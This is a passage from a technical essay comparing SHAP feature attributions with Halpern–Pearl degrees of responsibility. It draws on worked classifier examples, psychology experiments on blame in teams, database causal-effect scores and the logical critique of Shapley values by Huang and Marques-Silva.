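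They also disagree with Halpern and Pearl about Suzy and Billy, whom they hold equally responsible because the witness that singles out Suzy is that Billy's rock did not hit, which nobody decided. They argue that if two assassins shot at the same person, we would blame both, whichever bullet arrived first. That is plausible for blame but less convincing as an account of which rock broke the bottle.

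This disagreement disappears for a classifier with independent inputs, where the minimal sets of changes are the actual causes under the modified definition. Baier and colleagues' method would then amount to finding the actual causes and dividing the credit among their members by Shapley value. So testing for causes and dividing credit by Shapley value are not strict alternatives. SHAP combines two separate choices, what a coalition is worth and how to divide that worth. Most of the earlier complaints about background distributions concern the first choice, not the Shapley formula.

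Halpern has worked on both approaches. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) starts with a hundred fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, and so believes that holding back would make almost no difference. Judged individually, none of them is to blame, though the group clearly is. Friedenberg and Halpern assign blame to groups first. A group's blame is the amount by which it could have lowered the probability of the outcome, reduced according to how difficult it would have been to coordinate. They then divide the whole group's blame among its members.

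One account divides a group's blame among its members under three requirements. The shares must add up to the group's blame, and a member's name must not affect her share. If someone contributes at least as much to the blame of every group in one scenario as in another, her share in the first must also be at least as large as in the second. This last requirement is very like Lundberg and Lee's consistency. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all three. In one example, a committee votes down a bill that everyone thought should pass. Judged by the beliefs and costs of one member who voted no, the group's blame is about 0.39 and her share is 0.073. A second member has the same beliefs but could have changed her vote at a quarter of the cost, and her share is 0.120.

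Friedenberg and Halpern's measure uses changes in probability and does not test for actual causes. They also mention the philosopher David Cooper, who denied that collective blame can always be divided. He compared such blame to a stew, which is delicious because of how its flavours combine, with no single ingredient accounting for a definite amount of the taste. The same objection can be raised when a model's output depends on an interaction between features. It applies more to SHAP, whose values must add up to a fixed total, than to degrees of responsibility, which do not have to.

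### How people judge team-mates

Psychologists have tested whether Chockler and Halpern's formula, which they usually call the "structural model", matches people's judgements of responsibility. In the first such test, *Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010), 69 participants each played a game in a team with three computer players. In each of ten rounds, everyone had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. Participants then saw how far off each player's count was and whether the team had won, and rated each player's responsibility for the result from 0 to 10.

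Gerstenberg and Lagnado divided the participants among three rules for winning. Under one, the players' errors had to add up to no more than 6. Under another, nobody could be off by more than 2. Under the third, at least one player had to get the exact answer. The researchers compared three models:

- The matching model bases responsibility on the size of a player's own error.
- The counterfactual model gives full responsibility to but-for causes and none to anyone else.
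- The structural model uses 1/(k + 1).

For example, suppose a team loses if anyone is off by more than 2, and John is off by 4 and Toby by 3. The counterfactual model assigns no blame to either, since the team would still have lost if only one of them had done better. The structural model assigns each half of the maximum rating.

The structural model fit participants' ratings best, with a median correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.46 for the counterfactual model and 0.42 for the matching model. It was the best fit for 52 of the 69 participants, and the matching model was best for the other 17. Ratings also rose with the size of a player's error even when the size made no difference to the result, which the structural model cannot explain.

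A Shapley share would also have split the blame equally between John and Toby, and so would a simple rule that divides a fixed amount of responsibility among everyone who failed. Later experiments ruled out the simple rule. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a 2012 study by the same researchers, in which observers blamed members of a losing team. Each player had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times. The team won if C, D and at least one of A and B succeeded.

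Observers blamed A more when C was the only player to succeed than when B was. Dividing responsibility equally among those who failed would not predict this, because the same number of players failed in both cases. The difference makes sense, because A's failure mattered less when B had done the job that either of them could do. The structural model predicts it, giving A a degree of responsibility of 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. Shapley sharing over minimal groups would also predict it, with shares of 1/6 and 0.

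The structural model fits less well when all four players failed. Making any one of them decisive takes two changes, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, but observers blamed C and D more than A and B. The researchers explained this by the number of ways each player could become decisive, and extended the model to count them. C becomes decisive if D succeeds along with either A or B, whereas A becomes decisive only if both C and D succeed. Shapley shares already reflect this difference, and would be 5/12 each for C and D and 1/12 each for A and B. In this case at least, people's judgements seem closer to the Shapley shares than to the original formula.

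### How much a person was expected to matter

Lagnado and colleagues suggest that people also consider how critical a person seemed beforehand, which the structural model leaves out. When several bystanders fail to help a victim whom any one of them could have saved, the model treats each as a but-for cause with degree 1, however many there are. But people hold a lone bystander more responsible than a member of a crowd. The paper's simplest measure of criticality gives a player 1 if the team cannot win without them. If any one of n players would be enough, each gets 1/n.

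In a test of this, 40 online participants first rated how critical a player was in various teams and then how responsible that player was for various results. The simple measure correlated at 0.97 with the criticality ratings. The structural model alone correlated at 0.77 with the responsibility ratings, and a weighted combination of the model and criticality correlated at 0.90.

One result contradicts the formula. Suppose all four members of a team fail. If one success would have been enough, each member has a degree of responsibility of 1. If all four had to succeed, each has a degree of 1/4, because the other three would have to change first. Participants gave each member more responsibility when all four had to succeed. Shapley sharing does not explain this either, since it gives each member 1/4 in both cases.

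The distance from being decisive still mattered. When criticality stayed the same, the average rating out of 100 was 48 for a player two changes away from being decisive and 58 for a player one change away. For players who were already decisive, it was 82 in one case and 90 in another. The structural model predicts this order, but the gaps between the ratings don't match the gaps between its values of 1/3, 1/2 and 1. A simple but-for test combined with criticality did nearly as well overall, with a correlation of 0.89. So the experiment is better evidence that being decisive matters than that people grade the distance by 1/(k + 1).

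Lagnado and colleagues also conclude that people do not limit themselves to dividing a fixed amount of responsibility, which counts against any Shapley division as a description of their judgements. The earlier study of fever and cough could not have shown this, because it gave participants a fixed amount to divide. Neither Gerstenberg and Lagnado nor Lagnado and colleagues tested a Shapley share as a model, so their correlations do not show how well one would have matched people's judgements.

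### Averaging over what might have happened

A more recent theory of causal judgement does rely on averaging. In *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, Quillien and Lucas (2023) ask why people say that lightning caused a forest fire but seldom mention the oxygen, when the fire needed both. They propose that people imagine many ways the situation could have gone, favouring those that are likely in general and close to what happened. People then judge an event to be an important cause if it strongly affects the outcome across these alternatives.

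In Quillien and Lucas's model, each independent variable keeps its actual value with probability s and is otherwise redrawn at random, with common values more likely. In simple cases, the strength of a cause is its correlation with the outcome across these samples. Suppose a player draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins if both are coloured. One ball in ten is green in the first box, and four in ten are blue in the second. Alice draws green and blue, and wins. Both draws were necessary, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. But with s at 0.73, the value that best fits Quillien and Lucas's experiments, the correlation with winning is about 0.75 for the green ball and 0.58 for the blue one, so the rarer draw counts as the stronger cause.

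Quillien and Lucas also reanalysed other researchers' earlier experiments, which had found the same preference. When an outcome needs two events, people give an event more causal weight if it was unlikely and the other was likely. When either event is enough, they give it more weight if it was likely and the other was unlikely. Degrees of responsibility cannot reproduce either pattern, because they do not depend on probabilities. SHAP reproduces the first, as the AND classifier with one biased coin showed, but not the second. If either of two independent features is enough and both are present, their SHAP scores are equal however common each value is.

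The sampling model also fitted the team experiments slightly better than the combination of criticality and distance from being decisive, with a prediction error of 0.48 against 0.51 on the 2013 data. However, the older data do not clearly distinguish the competing theories. A version of the model that ignored what actually happened and sampled only from general probabilities also fitted them reasonably well, as did a rival theory based on whether a cause was necessary and sufficient. Quillien and Lucas ran four new experiments to separate these theories and report that only their theory accounts for the results. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tested judgements about a more realistic situation, with both direct and remote causes that did not always produce their effects. A new sampling model, which also describes the mental steps involved, did as well as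 the leading models.

This work gives some support to averaging, since people's judgements, like SHAP scores, depend on how common the alternatives are. But Quillien and Lucas's samples stay close to the actual case, and the strengths they compute do not have to add up to a fixed total. Their theory also applies only after people have decided which events were causes. They note that people probably never weigh a preempted event, such as Billy's throw. The Halpern–Pearl definitions address which events were causes, so the two accounts can complement each other.

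### From team-mates to features

Judgements about people and teams may not carry over to features. Lagnado and colleagues connect criticality with prospective responsibility, the duties a person has before anything happens, which a feature such as an applicant's income does not have. People may have blamed the triangle players for large but harmless errors because large errors suggest carelessness, and a feature cannot be careless. Quillien and Lucas's theory seems easier to transfer because it also covers events that are not actions, such as the draw of a ball. They also found that it fitted people's judgements of how much each state Joe Biden won in 2020 caused his victory, a case similar to a classifier with 50 weighted inputs.

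Applying the formula to features is difficult because it is unclear what counts as one change. Lagnado and colleagues point out that if one player is off by 3 and another by 5, with a limit of 2, bringing the second within the limit could count as one change or as three. Similarly, a bank can record an address in one field or split it into street, town and postcode. If an applicant's address has to change before some other feature becomes decisive, that feature's degree of responsibility is 1/2 with one field and could be 1/4 with three, although the bank's decisions are the same.

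Adding criticality to the measure would bring it closer to human judgement, but it would then need a background distribution, which the but-for test does not require. Lagnado and colleagues suggest a version of criticality for uncertain cases that compares the team's chance of winning if a player fails with its chance if the player succeeds. The equivalent for a feature would need probabilities for the values of all the other features.

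## Where do the two measures disagree on small classifiers?

Both scores can be worked out by hand for a classifier with two or three binary features, and seven cases show the main disagreements. XOR returns 1 when exactly one of its two features is 1, and majority returns 1 when at least two of its three features are 1. In the first six rows, the features in the background distribution are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the last row, they are still independent, but x1 is 1 for 99 per cent of the background, and x2 and x3 are each 1 for 10 per cent.

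| Classifier | Instance | Average output | SHAP scores | Degrees of responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 AND x2 | (1,1) | 1/4 | 3/8, 3/8 | 1, 1 |
| x1 OR x2 | (1,1) | 3/4 | 1/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| x1 OR x2 | (1,0) | 3/4 | 3/8, −1/8 | 1, 0 |
| Majority of three | (1,1,0) | 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, −1/6 | 1, 1, 0 |
| x1 XOR x2 | (1,1) | 1/2 | −1/4, −1/4 | 1, 1 |
| x1 OR (x2 AND x3) | (1,1,1) | 5/8 | 5/24, 2/24, 2/24 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
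| x1 AND (x2 OR x3), biased coins | (1,1,1) | 0.188 | 0.007, 0.402, 0.402 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |

### Both needed, or either enough

Both scores are lower for OR than for AND at (1,1), but for different reasons. The degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2, as it did for the two matches, because changing either value alone leaves the output at 1. The SHAP score falls from 3/8 to 1/8 because OR returns 1 for three quarters of all inputs, which leaves only 1/4 to divide between the two features. Whichever feature is fixed first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, and the second adds nothing.

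The gap between the two SHAP scores depends on how likely each feature is to be 1. If each feature is independently 1 with probability p, each gets a score of (1 − p²)/2 under AND and (1 − p)²/2 under OR. The AND score is higher for every p strictly between 0 and 1, but both scores approach 1/2 as p approaches 0. When nearly everyone in the background has two zeros, SHAP therefore barely distinguishes the case where both values were needed from the case where either was enough. The degree of responsibility stays at 1 for AND and 1/2 for OR whatever p is.

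### Values that work against the output

At (1,0), OR returns 1 because of x1, despite x2. Fixing x2 at 0 before x1 is fixed lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2, while fixing it after x1 changes nothing. Averaging these two changes gives x2 a SHAP score of −1/8. Its degree of responsibility is 0, since no minimal set of changes that flips the output includes it.

The dissenting vote in the majority classifier, x3, is a similar case. If it comes first, it lowers the expected output from 1/2 to 1/4. If it comes second, it lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2, and if it comes last, it has no effect. Each position is equally likely, so the average is −1/6. Each of the two votes in favour adds 1/4 if it comes first or second and 1/2 if it comes last, for an average of 1/3.

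A rejected borrower can't tell from a degree of responsibility of 0 whether a value was irrelevant or counted in their favour. SHAP has the advantage of distinguishing these two cases.

The sign of a Shapley score needs careful interpretation, as XOR shows. Knowing one feature leaves the expected output at 1/2, and knowing the second lowers it to 0, so each feature's score, averaged over both orders, is −1/4. The scores are negative because the two values together lower the expected output, not because either value counts against the result of 0. If the developer swapped the labels 0 and 1, both scores would become +1/4, while both degrees of responsibility would stay at 1.

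### Features with more than two values

The two measures can also disagree in another way when features have several possible values. Bertossi and Reyes (2021), in *Answer-Set Programs for Reasoning about Counterfactual Interventions and Responsibility Scores for Classification*, build a small classifier from 14 days of weather records. It predicts whether people will play tennis, given the outlook (sunny, overcast or rain), the temperature (high, medium or low), the humidity (high or normal) and the wind (strong or weak). It predicts yes for a rainy day with high temperature, normal humidity and weak wind.

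Raising the humidity changes the prediction to no, and so does changing the outlook to sunny and the wind to strong together. No other minimal set of changes does this. The SHAP scores here assume that all 36 combinations of weather are equally common, which gives an average output of 25/36.

| Feature value | SHAP score | Degree of responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal humidity | 0.338 | 1 |
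| Weak wind | 0.060 | 1/2 |
| Rain | −0.005 | 1/2 |
| High temperature | −0.088 | 0 |

Rain is part of a cause of the prediction, but its SHAP score is almost 0. The classifier always predicts play when it is overcast, and predicts it more often when it rains than when it is sunny. Rain therefore makes a prediction of play less likely than overcast weather does but more likely than sunny weather does, and the two differences nearly cancel in the SHAP score. The degree of responsibility requires only one alternative that can help change the prediction, so sunny weather is enough to give rain a responsibility of 1/2.

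This cancelling can hide a dependence. Responsibility can instead overstate one, because it counts only the best alternative. Bertossi points out that, in databases, one replacement value might change a result while all the others leave it unchanged, and the ordinary degree of responsibility would not reflect this. The proposed remedy is to average over the replacement values, which makes responsibility more like SHAP.

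### Counting the routes

In the classifier x1 OR (x2 AND x3), x1 alone is enough for the output, while x2 and x3 are enough only together. Many people would expect x1 to get a higher score, and with SHAP it does. Adding x1 first raises the expected output from 5/8 to 1, adding it second raises it from 3/4 to 1, and adding it last changes nothing. The average increase is 5/24, compared with 2/24 for each of the other features. But all three features have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because changing x1 together with either x2 or x3 changes the output.

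Salimi, Bertossi and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying Causal Effects on Query Answering in Databases*, raised this objection to responsibility with a slightly larger example. A database records six connections between places, which form three paths from a to b, with one, two and three connections. A user asks whether there is a path from a to b. A connection becomes decisive only after one deletion on each of the two other paths, so all six have a degree of responsibility of 1/3. Salimi and colleagues argue that connections on shorter paths contribute more to the answer, and that the direct connection from a to b contributes the most.

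One proposed alternative to responsibility is the causal-effect score. A fact's score is the probability that the answer is yes when that fact is present, minus the probability when it is absent, if every other fact in the database is independently kept with probability 1/2. The direct connection scores 0.656, each connection on the two-step path 0.219, and each one on the three-step path 0.094. For x1 OR (x2 AND x3), x1 scores 3/4, because the output is always 1 when x1 is 1 and has a 1/4 probability of being 1 when x1 is 0. x2 and x3 score 1/4 each.

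Bertossi (2020), in *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning*, admits that this definition may look arbitrary. But Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues (2019), in *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering*, proved that it is the same as the Banzhaf index, an older measure of voting power. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, point out that the Banzhaf index differs from the Shapley value in giving every coalition the same weight. Banzhaf scores have no fixed total, and for the six connections they add up to 1.375, although the answer is worth only 1.

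In support, Salimi and colleagues cite evidence that observers of losing teams considered how many ways each player could have become decisive.

### When the routes change the ranking

Counting routes can do more than break ties. Azúa and Bertossi (2025), in *Causality-Based Scores Alignment in Explainable Data Management*, give a database example that amounts to a classifier with nine features, all equal to 1. It returns 1 if either of these conditions holds:

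- x1 is 1, and so is x4 or x5.
- x2 or x3 is 1, and so is at least one of x6, x7, x8 and x9.

Feature x4 becomes decisive only after x2, x3 and x5 change, so its degree of responsibility is 1/4. Feature x6 becomes decisive only after x1, x7, x8 and x9 change, so its degree is 1/5. Their Shapley values are in the opposite order, at 0.060 for x4 and 0.067 for x6, partly because x4 can produce the output only with x1, while x6 can do so with either x2 or x3.

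In this database game, a fact outside the coalition is missing, which is equivalent in SHAP to a background where every feature is 0. If the background features are fair coin flips instead, the SHAP scores are about 0.011 for x4 and 0.006 for x6, the same order as responsibility gives. But such reversals can still occur with fair coins. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if x1 or x2 is 1 and, in addition, either x3 is 1 or at least three of x4 to x7 are. When all seven features are 1, x1 becomes decisive after one other feature is changed, whereas x3 needs two changes. Their degrees of responsibility are 1/2 and 1/3, but their SHAP scores are about 0.105 and 0.124. Six different pairs of changes would make x3 decisive, while only one single change would make x1 decisive.

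### A reply to the objection

In x1 OR (x2 AND x3), every feature is one change away from being decisive, so the tied degrees correctly measure that distance. The list of minimal sets shows that reversing the output requires changing x1 and either x2 or x3, a useful fact the degrees omit.

The causal-effect score has a more serious gap. With two fair coins as features, it gives 1/2 to each feature of both AND and OR, so it does not distinguish cases where both values were needed from cases where either was enough. For XOR it gives 0 to both features, since the output is equally likely to be 1 whichever value a feature takes, even though changing either one would have changed the output. Salimi and colleagues proved that a fact has a positive causal effect exactly when it is an actual cause, but only for monotone queries, where adding facts can never turn a yes into a no. Many classifiers,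 including XOR, are not monotone.

Azúa and Bertossi note that whether responsibility or causal effect gives more intuitive results depends on the query and the database. They prove that the two scores always rank facts the same way for one simple kind of query, which asks whether several lists have an item in common. For a broad class of other queries, they show how to build a database on which the rankings conflict.

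A score can also reflect both distance and number. *Shapley Revisited* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025) defines such scores using minimal supports, which are sets of facts that are enough for the answer and contain no unnecessary facts. A fact's score is the sum of the weights of the minimal supports it belongs to, and each support's weight depends on its size. The weights can be chosen so that one small support outweighs any number of larger ones, or so that the number of supports matters more. For x1 OR (x2 AND x3), the minimal supports are {x1} and {x2, x3}. If each support's weight is 1 divided by its size, x1 scores 1 and x2 and x3 score 1/2 each.

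Bienvenu and colleagues prove that every score in this family is the Shapley value of some game. The objection about routes is therefore an argument for using more of the information in the minimal sets than the size of the smallest one, but not for SHAP's particular game, in which a coalition's value is an expected output.

### Can axioms settle it?

Livshits and colleagues say that the case for any one measure over the others is "yet to be established", but they favour the Shapley value because of its axioms and wide use. Other scores have uniqueness theorems too. Azúa and Bertossi (2025), in *The Causal-Effect Score in Data Management*, extend the causal effect to arbitrary probabilities and show that it is the only score that satisfies a particular set of four properties. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) proves uniqueness for a version of the Johnston index, another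 measure of voting power.

Bienvenu and colleagues argue that there is no single valid measure of responsibility. When they translate Shapley's four axioms from games into statements about yes-or-no queries, they find only two clearly desirable. Additivity is not one of them. It makes sense when a player takes part in two games that pay out money, but it is much less clear why anyone should add two yes-or-no answers. A uniqueness theorem shows that only one measure satisfies a set of axioms, but people who want different things from an explanation can reasonably reject those axioms.

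### When common values lose their credit

The two measures rank the features in opposite orders in the last row of the first table, where the classifier is x1 AND (x2 OR x3). At (1,1,1), changing x1 alone changes the output, so its degree of responsibility is 1. If x1 stays fixed, both x2 and x3 have to change to alter the output, so each has a degree of 1/2. But the SHAP score is about 0.007 for x1 and about 0.402 for each of the others, which is 55 times as much.

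The calculation needs only a few expected outputs.

| Features fixed at 1 | Expected output |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.1881 |
| x1 | 0.19 |
| x2, or x3, or both | 0.99 |
| x1 and at least one other | 1 |

Adding x1 first raises the expected output by 0.0019, and adding it second or last raises the output by 0.01. Adding x2 first raises the output by 0.8019. Adding x2 second raises the output by 0.81 if x1 came first, but has no effect if x3 came first. Adding x2 last also has no effect.

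A general formula explains why x1 does so badly. For a binary feature that is independent of the others, let p be the proportion of the background that shares the instance's value. Fixing the feature raises the expected output by (1 − p) times the effect of switching it from the other value. The same factor applies in every coalition, so

SHAP score = (1 − p) × average effect of switching the feature

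where the average uses the Shapley weights. For x1, the average effect of switching is 0.73, but 1 − p is only 0.01. For x2, the average effect is 0.447 and 1 − p is 0.9. Without the factor for rarity, x1 would come first.

Here, x1 can have a lower SHAP score than x2 only if x1 = 1 is more common than x2 = 1, and the same holds for the other features. The classifier returns 1 only when x1 is 1, so if x1 = 1 were no more common than x2 = 1, adding x1 to any coalition that contains neither would raise the expected output at least as much as adding x2. With fair coins, for example, the scores are 11/24 for x1 and 2/24 for each of the others, in the same order as the degrees of responsibility.

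The extended causal effect also ranks x1 last, with a score of 0.19 against 0.891 for each of the others. SHAP gives x1 a low score mainly because x1 = 1 is common, but the causal effect ignores how common a feature's own value is. Its score for x1 is low because switching x1 changes the output only when x2 or x3 is 1, which is true of just 19 per cent of the background.

### Is the oxygen a cause of the fire?

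The classifier has the same structure as a fire that needs oxygen and something to light it. Let x1 be the oxygen, x2 a lightning strike and x3 a dropped match, and suppose all three were present. Quillien and Lucas observed that people asked about such a fire seldom mention the oxygen. SHAP also gives oxygen little weight, because it is nearly always there and so hardly helps to explain why this place burned when most places did not.

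But the fire did depend on the oxygen. Removing the oxygen would have prevented the fire, whereas removing the lightning would have left the match to start it. The degree of responsibility reflects this dependence. Someone who wants to know how to put out a fire has good reason to care about oxygen, however common it is.

People's usual answer also depends on the setting. In a laboratory designed to keep oxygen out, an investigator would ask how the oxygen got in. If x1, like x2 and x3, is 1 for only 10 per cent of the background, its SHAP score rises from 0.007 to 0.657 and the other two scores fall to 0.162 each. The degrees of responsibility are still 1, 1/2 and 1/2, because neither the classifier nor the instance has changed.

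The right ranking therefore depends on whether rarity should count. As with the biased coin in the AND classifier, rarity should count if the question is why this output differs from the usual one. If the question is what the output depended on, a score of 0.007 is misleading, because a reader could easily conclude that x1 hardly mattered.

A useful explanation often has to leave out standing conditions such as oxygen, and a defender of SHAP can cite this in reply. A supporter of actual causation could leave them out too, by using a normality ranking. But this reply concerns which causes are worth mentioning. It does not show that x1 = 1 had less to do with producing the output than x2 = 1 or x3 = 1, since changing either x2 or x3 alone would not have changed the output.

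### What each score keeps

Each score retains some facts about the classifier and the instance and loses others.

| Information | SHAP score | Degree of responsibility | Causal effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign: whether a value raised or lowered the output | Kept | Discarded | Kept |
| Total: a fixed amount shared among the features | Kept | Discarded | Discarded |
| Rarity of the feature's own value | Kept | Discarded | Discarded |
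| Rarity of the other features' values | Kept | Discarded | Kept in the extended version |
| Number of routes to the output | Kept, but mixed with rarity | Discarded | Kept |
| Decisiveness: whether changing this value alone would change the output | Discarded | Kept | Discarded |

Some of these properties are incompatible. A score cannot give every decisive feature the maximum value and also have a fixed total, as the 6–5 vote showed.

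There is also no single SHAP cutoff that separates decisive features from the rest across classifiers, even when the features are independent fair coin flips. When all five features of a five-way AND are 1, each is decisive and scores about 0.194. When all three features of x1 OR (x2 AND x3) are 1, x1 is not decisive but scores higher, at 0.208.

SHAP's calculation nevertheless contains this information. Naudot and colleagues describe a simpler score, leave-one-out, which is the worth of the full coalition minus its worth without one feature. In SHAP's game with independent features, this is the change a feature makes when it is added last. For a classifier that returns 0 or 1, this change is non-zero exactly when replacing only that feature's value with some value from the background data would change the output. In x1 AND (x2 OR x3), it is 0.01 for x1 and 0 for the others. SHAP averages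 it with the changes the feature makes when added earlier, so with n features it gets only 1/n of the weight.

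## Should a feature outside every minimal reason get any credit?

In the majority classifier, the dissenting vote belongs to no minimal set of changes, but its SHAP score is −1/6. Some researchers who use logic to explain classifiers consider any non-zero score for such a feature a mistake. Their argument relies on contrastive explanations and a second kind of minimal set, the abductive explanation.

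### Guarantees and changes

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever the other features are. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who is neither male nor a property owner. The classifier rejects everyone with those two values, whatever their employment or address, so they explain the rejection. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of changes that alters the output. According to *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026), an abductive explanation shows why the classifier assigned this class, and a contrastive explanation shows why it did not assign another.

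At (1,1), the OR classifier has two abductive explanations, {x1} and {x2}, since fixing either feature at 1 guarantees an output of 1. Its only contrastive explanation is {x1, x2}. At the same point, the AND classifier has one abductive explanation, {x1, x2}, and two contrastive explanations, {x1} and {x2}.

This symmetry holds in general. Fixing a set of features guarantees the output only if the set includes at least one member of every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, the features in the missed explanation could change and alter the output. In a minimal set that guarantees the output, which is an abductive explanation, each feature is the set's only member from some contrastive explanation. The same reasoning works with the two kinds of explanation exchanged. A feature therefore appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one. Logicians call such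 features relevant and all others irrelevant.

In an input-output causal model, the contrastive explanations are the actual causes under Halpern's modified definition. So a feature is relevant exactly when its value is part of an actual cause, or equivalently, when its degree of responsibility is above 0.

The two older Halpern–Pearl definitions can count a feature outside every minimal reason as a cause. In Halpern's lamp example, switches B and C match, which is enough to turn on the light whatever the position of switch A. A is therefore irrelevant, but both definitions count it as a cause. SHAP also gives A a nonzero score. If all 27 switch settings are equally common, A scores −1/27, and B and C score 7/54 each.

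### A classifier that switches rules

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that exact SHAP scores mislead people about which features matter. One of their examples is a function of three binary features that returns x2 if x1 is 1, and x3 if x1 is 0. It could describe a bank that decides whether to grant a loan (output 1) by looking at salary (x2) for employees (x1 = 1) and savings (x3) for self-employed people (x1 = 0). In the table, each feature in the background is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, as in all of Huang and Marques-Silva's calculations.

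| Instance | Output | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations | SHAP scores | Degrees of responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1,0,1) | 0 | {x1, x2} | {x1}, {x2} | −1/4, −3/8, 1/8 | 1, 1, 0 |
| (1,1,1) | 1 | {x1, x2}, {x2, x3} | {x2}, {x1, x3} | 0, 3/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1, 1/2 |

The first applicant is an employee with a low salary and good savings. The first two facts guarantee the refusal, so the savings (x3) are irrelevant, yet their Shapley value is 1/8. Fixing x3 at 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 3/4 if no other feature is fixed, and from 1/4 to 1/2 if only x2 is fixed. Once x1 is fixed, x3 has no effect. Since x3 comes before x1 in half of the orders and adds 1/4 in each of them, its average contribution is 1/8.

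The second applicant also has a good salary and gets the loan. Being an employee (x1) is now relevant, because a self-employed person with poor savings would have been refused. Its SHAP score is nevertheless 0, because two effects cancel. If only the salary is known, fixing x1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1. If only the savings are known, fixing x1 lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2. In the remaining orders, fixing x1 changes nothing.

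An irrelevant feature can even have the largest Shapley score. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) use a classifier with four binary features that returns 1 if x1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. At (0,0,0,0) it returns 0. Changing x2, x3 or x4 alone would produce a 1, so each is a but-for cause. Changing x1 alone would not, and the other three values guarantee a 0 whatever x1 is, so x1 is irrelevant.

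The average output is 3/16. Since the classifier never returns 1 when x1 is 1, fixing x1 at 0 doubles the expected output of any coalition it joins. Averaging the resulting changes over all feature orders gives x1 a score of 11/64, or about 0.172. The three features that matter score −23/192 each, or about −0.120, so x1 ranks first by absolute score.

### How often this happens

Huang and Marques-Silva checked every function of four binary features at every possible instance. The percentages below are from *Explainability is NOT a Game*, which leaves out the two constant functions.

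| Problem | Functions with at least one affected instance |
| --- | --- |
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one, ignoring sign | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score, ignoring sign | 1.90% |

These figures overstate how common the problem is for a single output, because a function is counted if even one of its 16 instances has the problem. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 105,184 of 1,048,544 instances, or about one in ten. An irrelevant feature had the largest score in 1,664 instances, or about one in 630.

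The rates were often higher for decision trees that Huang and Marques-Silva trained on six public datasets with between 6 and 10 binary features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in more than half of the instances for three of the datasets, and in 3 per cent of instances for the least affected dataset. For one dataset, at least two of the top three features were irrelevant in about a quarter of instances. No relevant feature had a score of 0 in any of these trees.

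Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that the problems are not limited to small functions. For example, to make a relevant feature score 0, they take two copies of any function, each with its own features, and add a feature that selects which copy to use. If both copies have the same input values and return 1, the selector's effects cancel. The bank's classifier is the simplest case, with copies that return x2 and x3.

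The proofs show that such functions exist for arbitrarily many features, but not that they are common. Huang and Marques-Silva also give lower bounds on their number, which they describe as loose. With four features, the bound on functions where an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score is about 250, while the true number is 65,320. As features are added, the bound shrinks toward zero as a share of all functions.

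### Is a non-zero score an error?

A defender of SHAP can accept all these calculations, because a SHAP score measures movement from an average. Good savings make a loan more likely when the applicant's employment status is unknown. They add something to two coalitions, so the null-player axiom does not require a score of 0. The correct score is 1/8 on SHAP's own terms.

The critics reply that people were told to expect something else. Huang and Marques-Silva quote an influential early proposal for Shapley-based explanations, by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, in which a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. SHAP does not meet this condition if "the prediction" means the output for this instance and influence means being part of a reason for it.

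Another defence of SHAP appeals to the sign of the score. The refused applicant's savings have a positive score while the other two features have negative ones, so the savings count in the applicant's favour, not as a reason for the refusal. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence, arguing that x1 in their four-feature example plays no role in setting the output to 0 or in changing it.

The second half of that claim seems too strong. In the bank example, becoming self-employed would have got the applicant the loan, but only because the savings were good. Similarly, changing x2 alone in the four-feature classifier works only because x1 is 0. A contrastive explanation lists the features that have to change but omits the values that have to stay the same for the change to work. A positive score for such a value is informative, even though the value did not help cause the refusal.

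This defence does not cover every irrelevant feature. In another of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples, x1 AND (x2 OR x3) at (0,0,1), the output is 0, and x1 being 0 is enough to guarantee it. Changing x1 to 1 would make the output 1 whatever the value of x2, because x3 is 1. So x2 is neither part of the reason for the output nor a condition for changing it. It still scores −1/24, in the same direction as the output, because x2 being 0 makes an output of 0 more likely when the other values are unknown. The only remaining defence of this score is that SHAP measures movement from an average.

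When a relevant feature scores 0, the zero is a coincidence that a better background distribution can often remove. If the features are independent, x1's score for the second loan applicant is proportional to the share of people with good salaries minus the share with good savings, so it was 0 only because both shares were 1/2. But the refused applicant's savings, though irrelevant, get a positive score under every independent background that includes both employed and self-employed people, and both good and poor savings. Irrelevant features get credit because the score averages over cases where the other values are unknown.

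The critique is therefore convincing against reading a ranking of SHAP scores as a list of reasons for an output, but it does not refute SHAP as a measure of how much each feature moves the output from an average.

### Changing what a coalition is worth

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values in explainability "fundamentally flawed". *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) narrows the criticism to how SHAP assigns a value to a coalition, and keeps Shapley's averaging.

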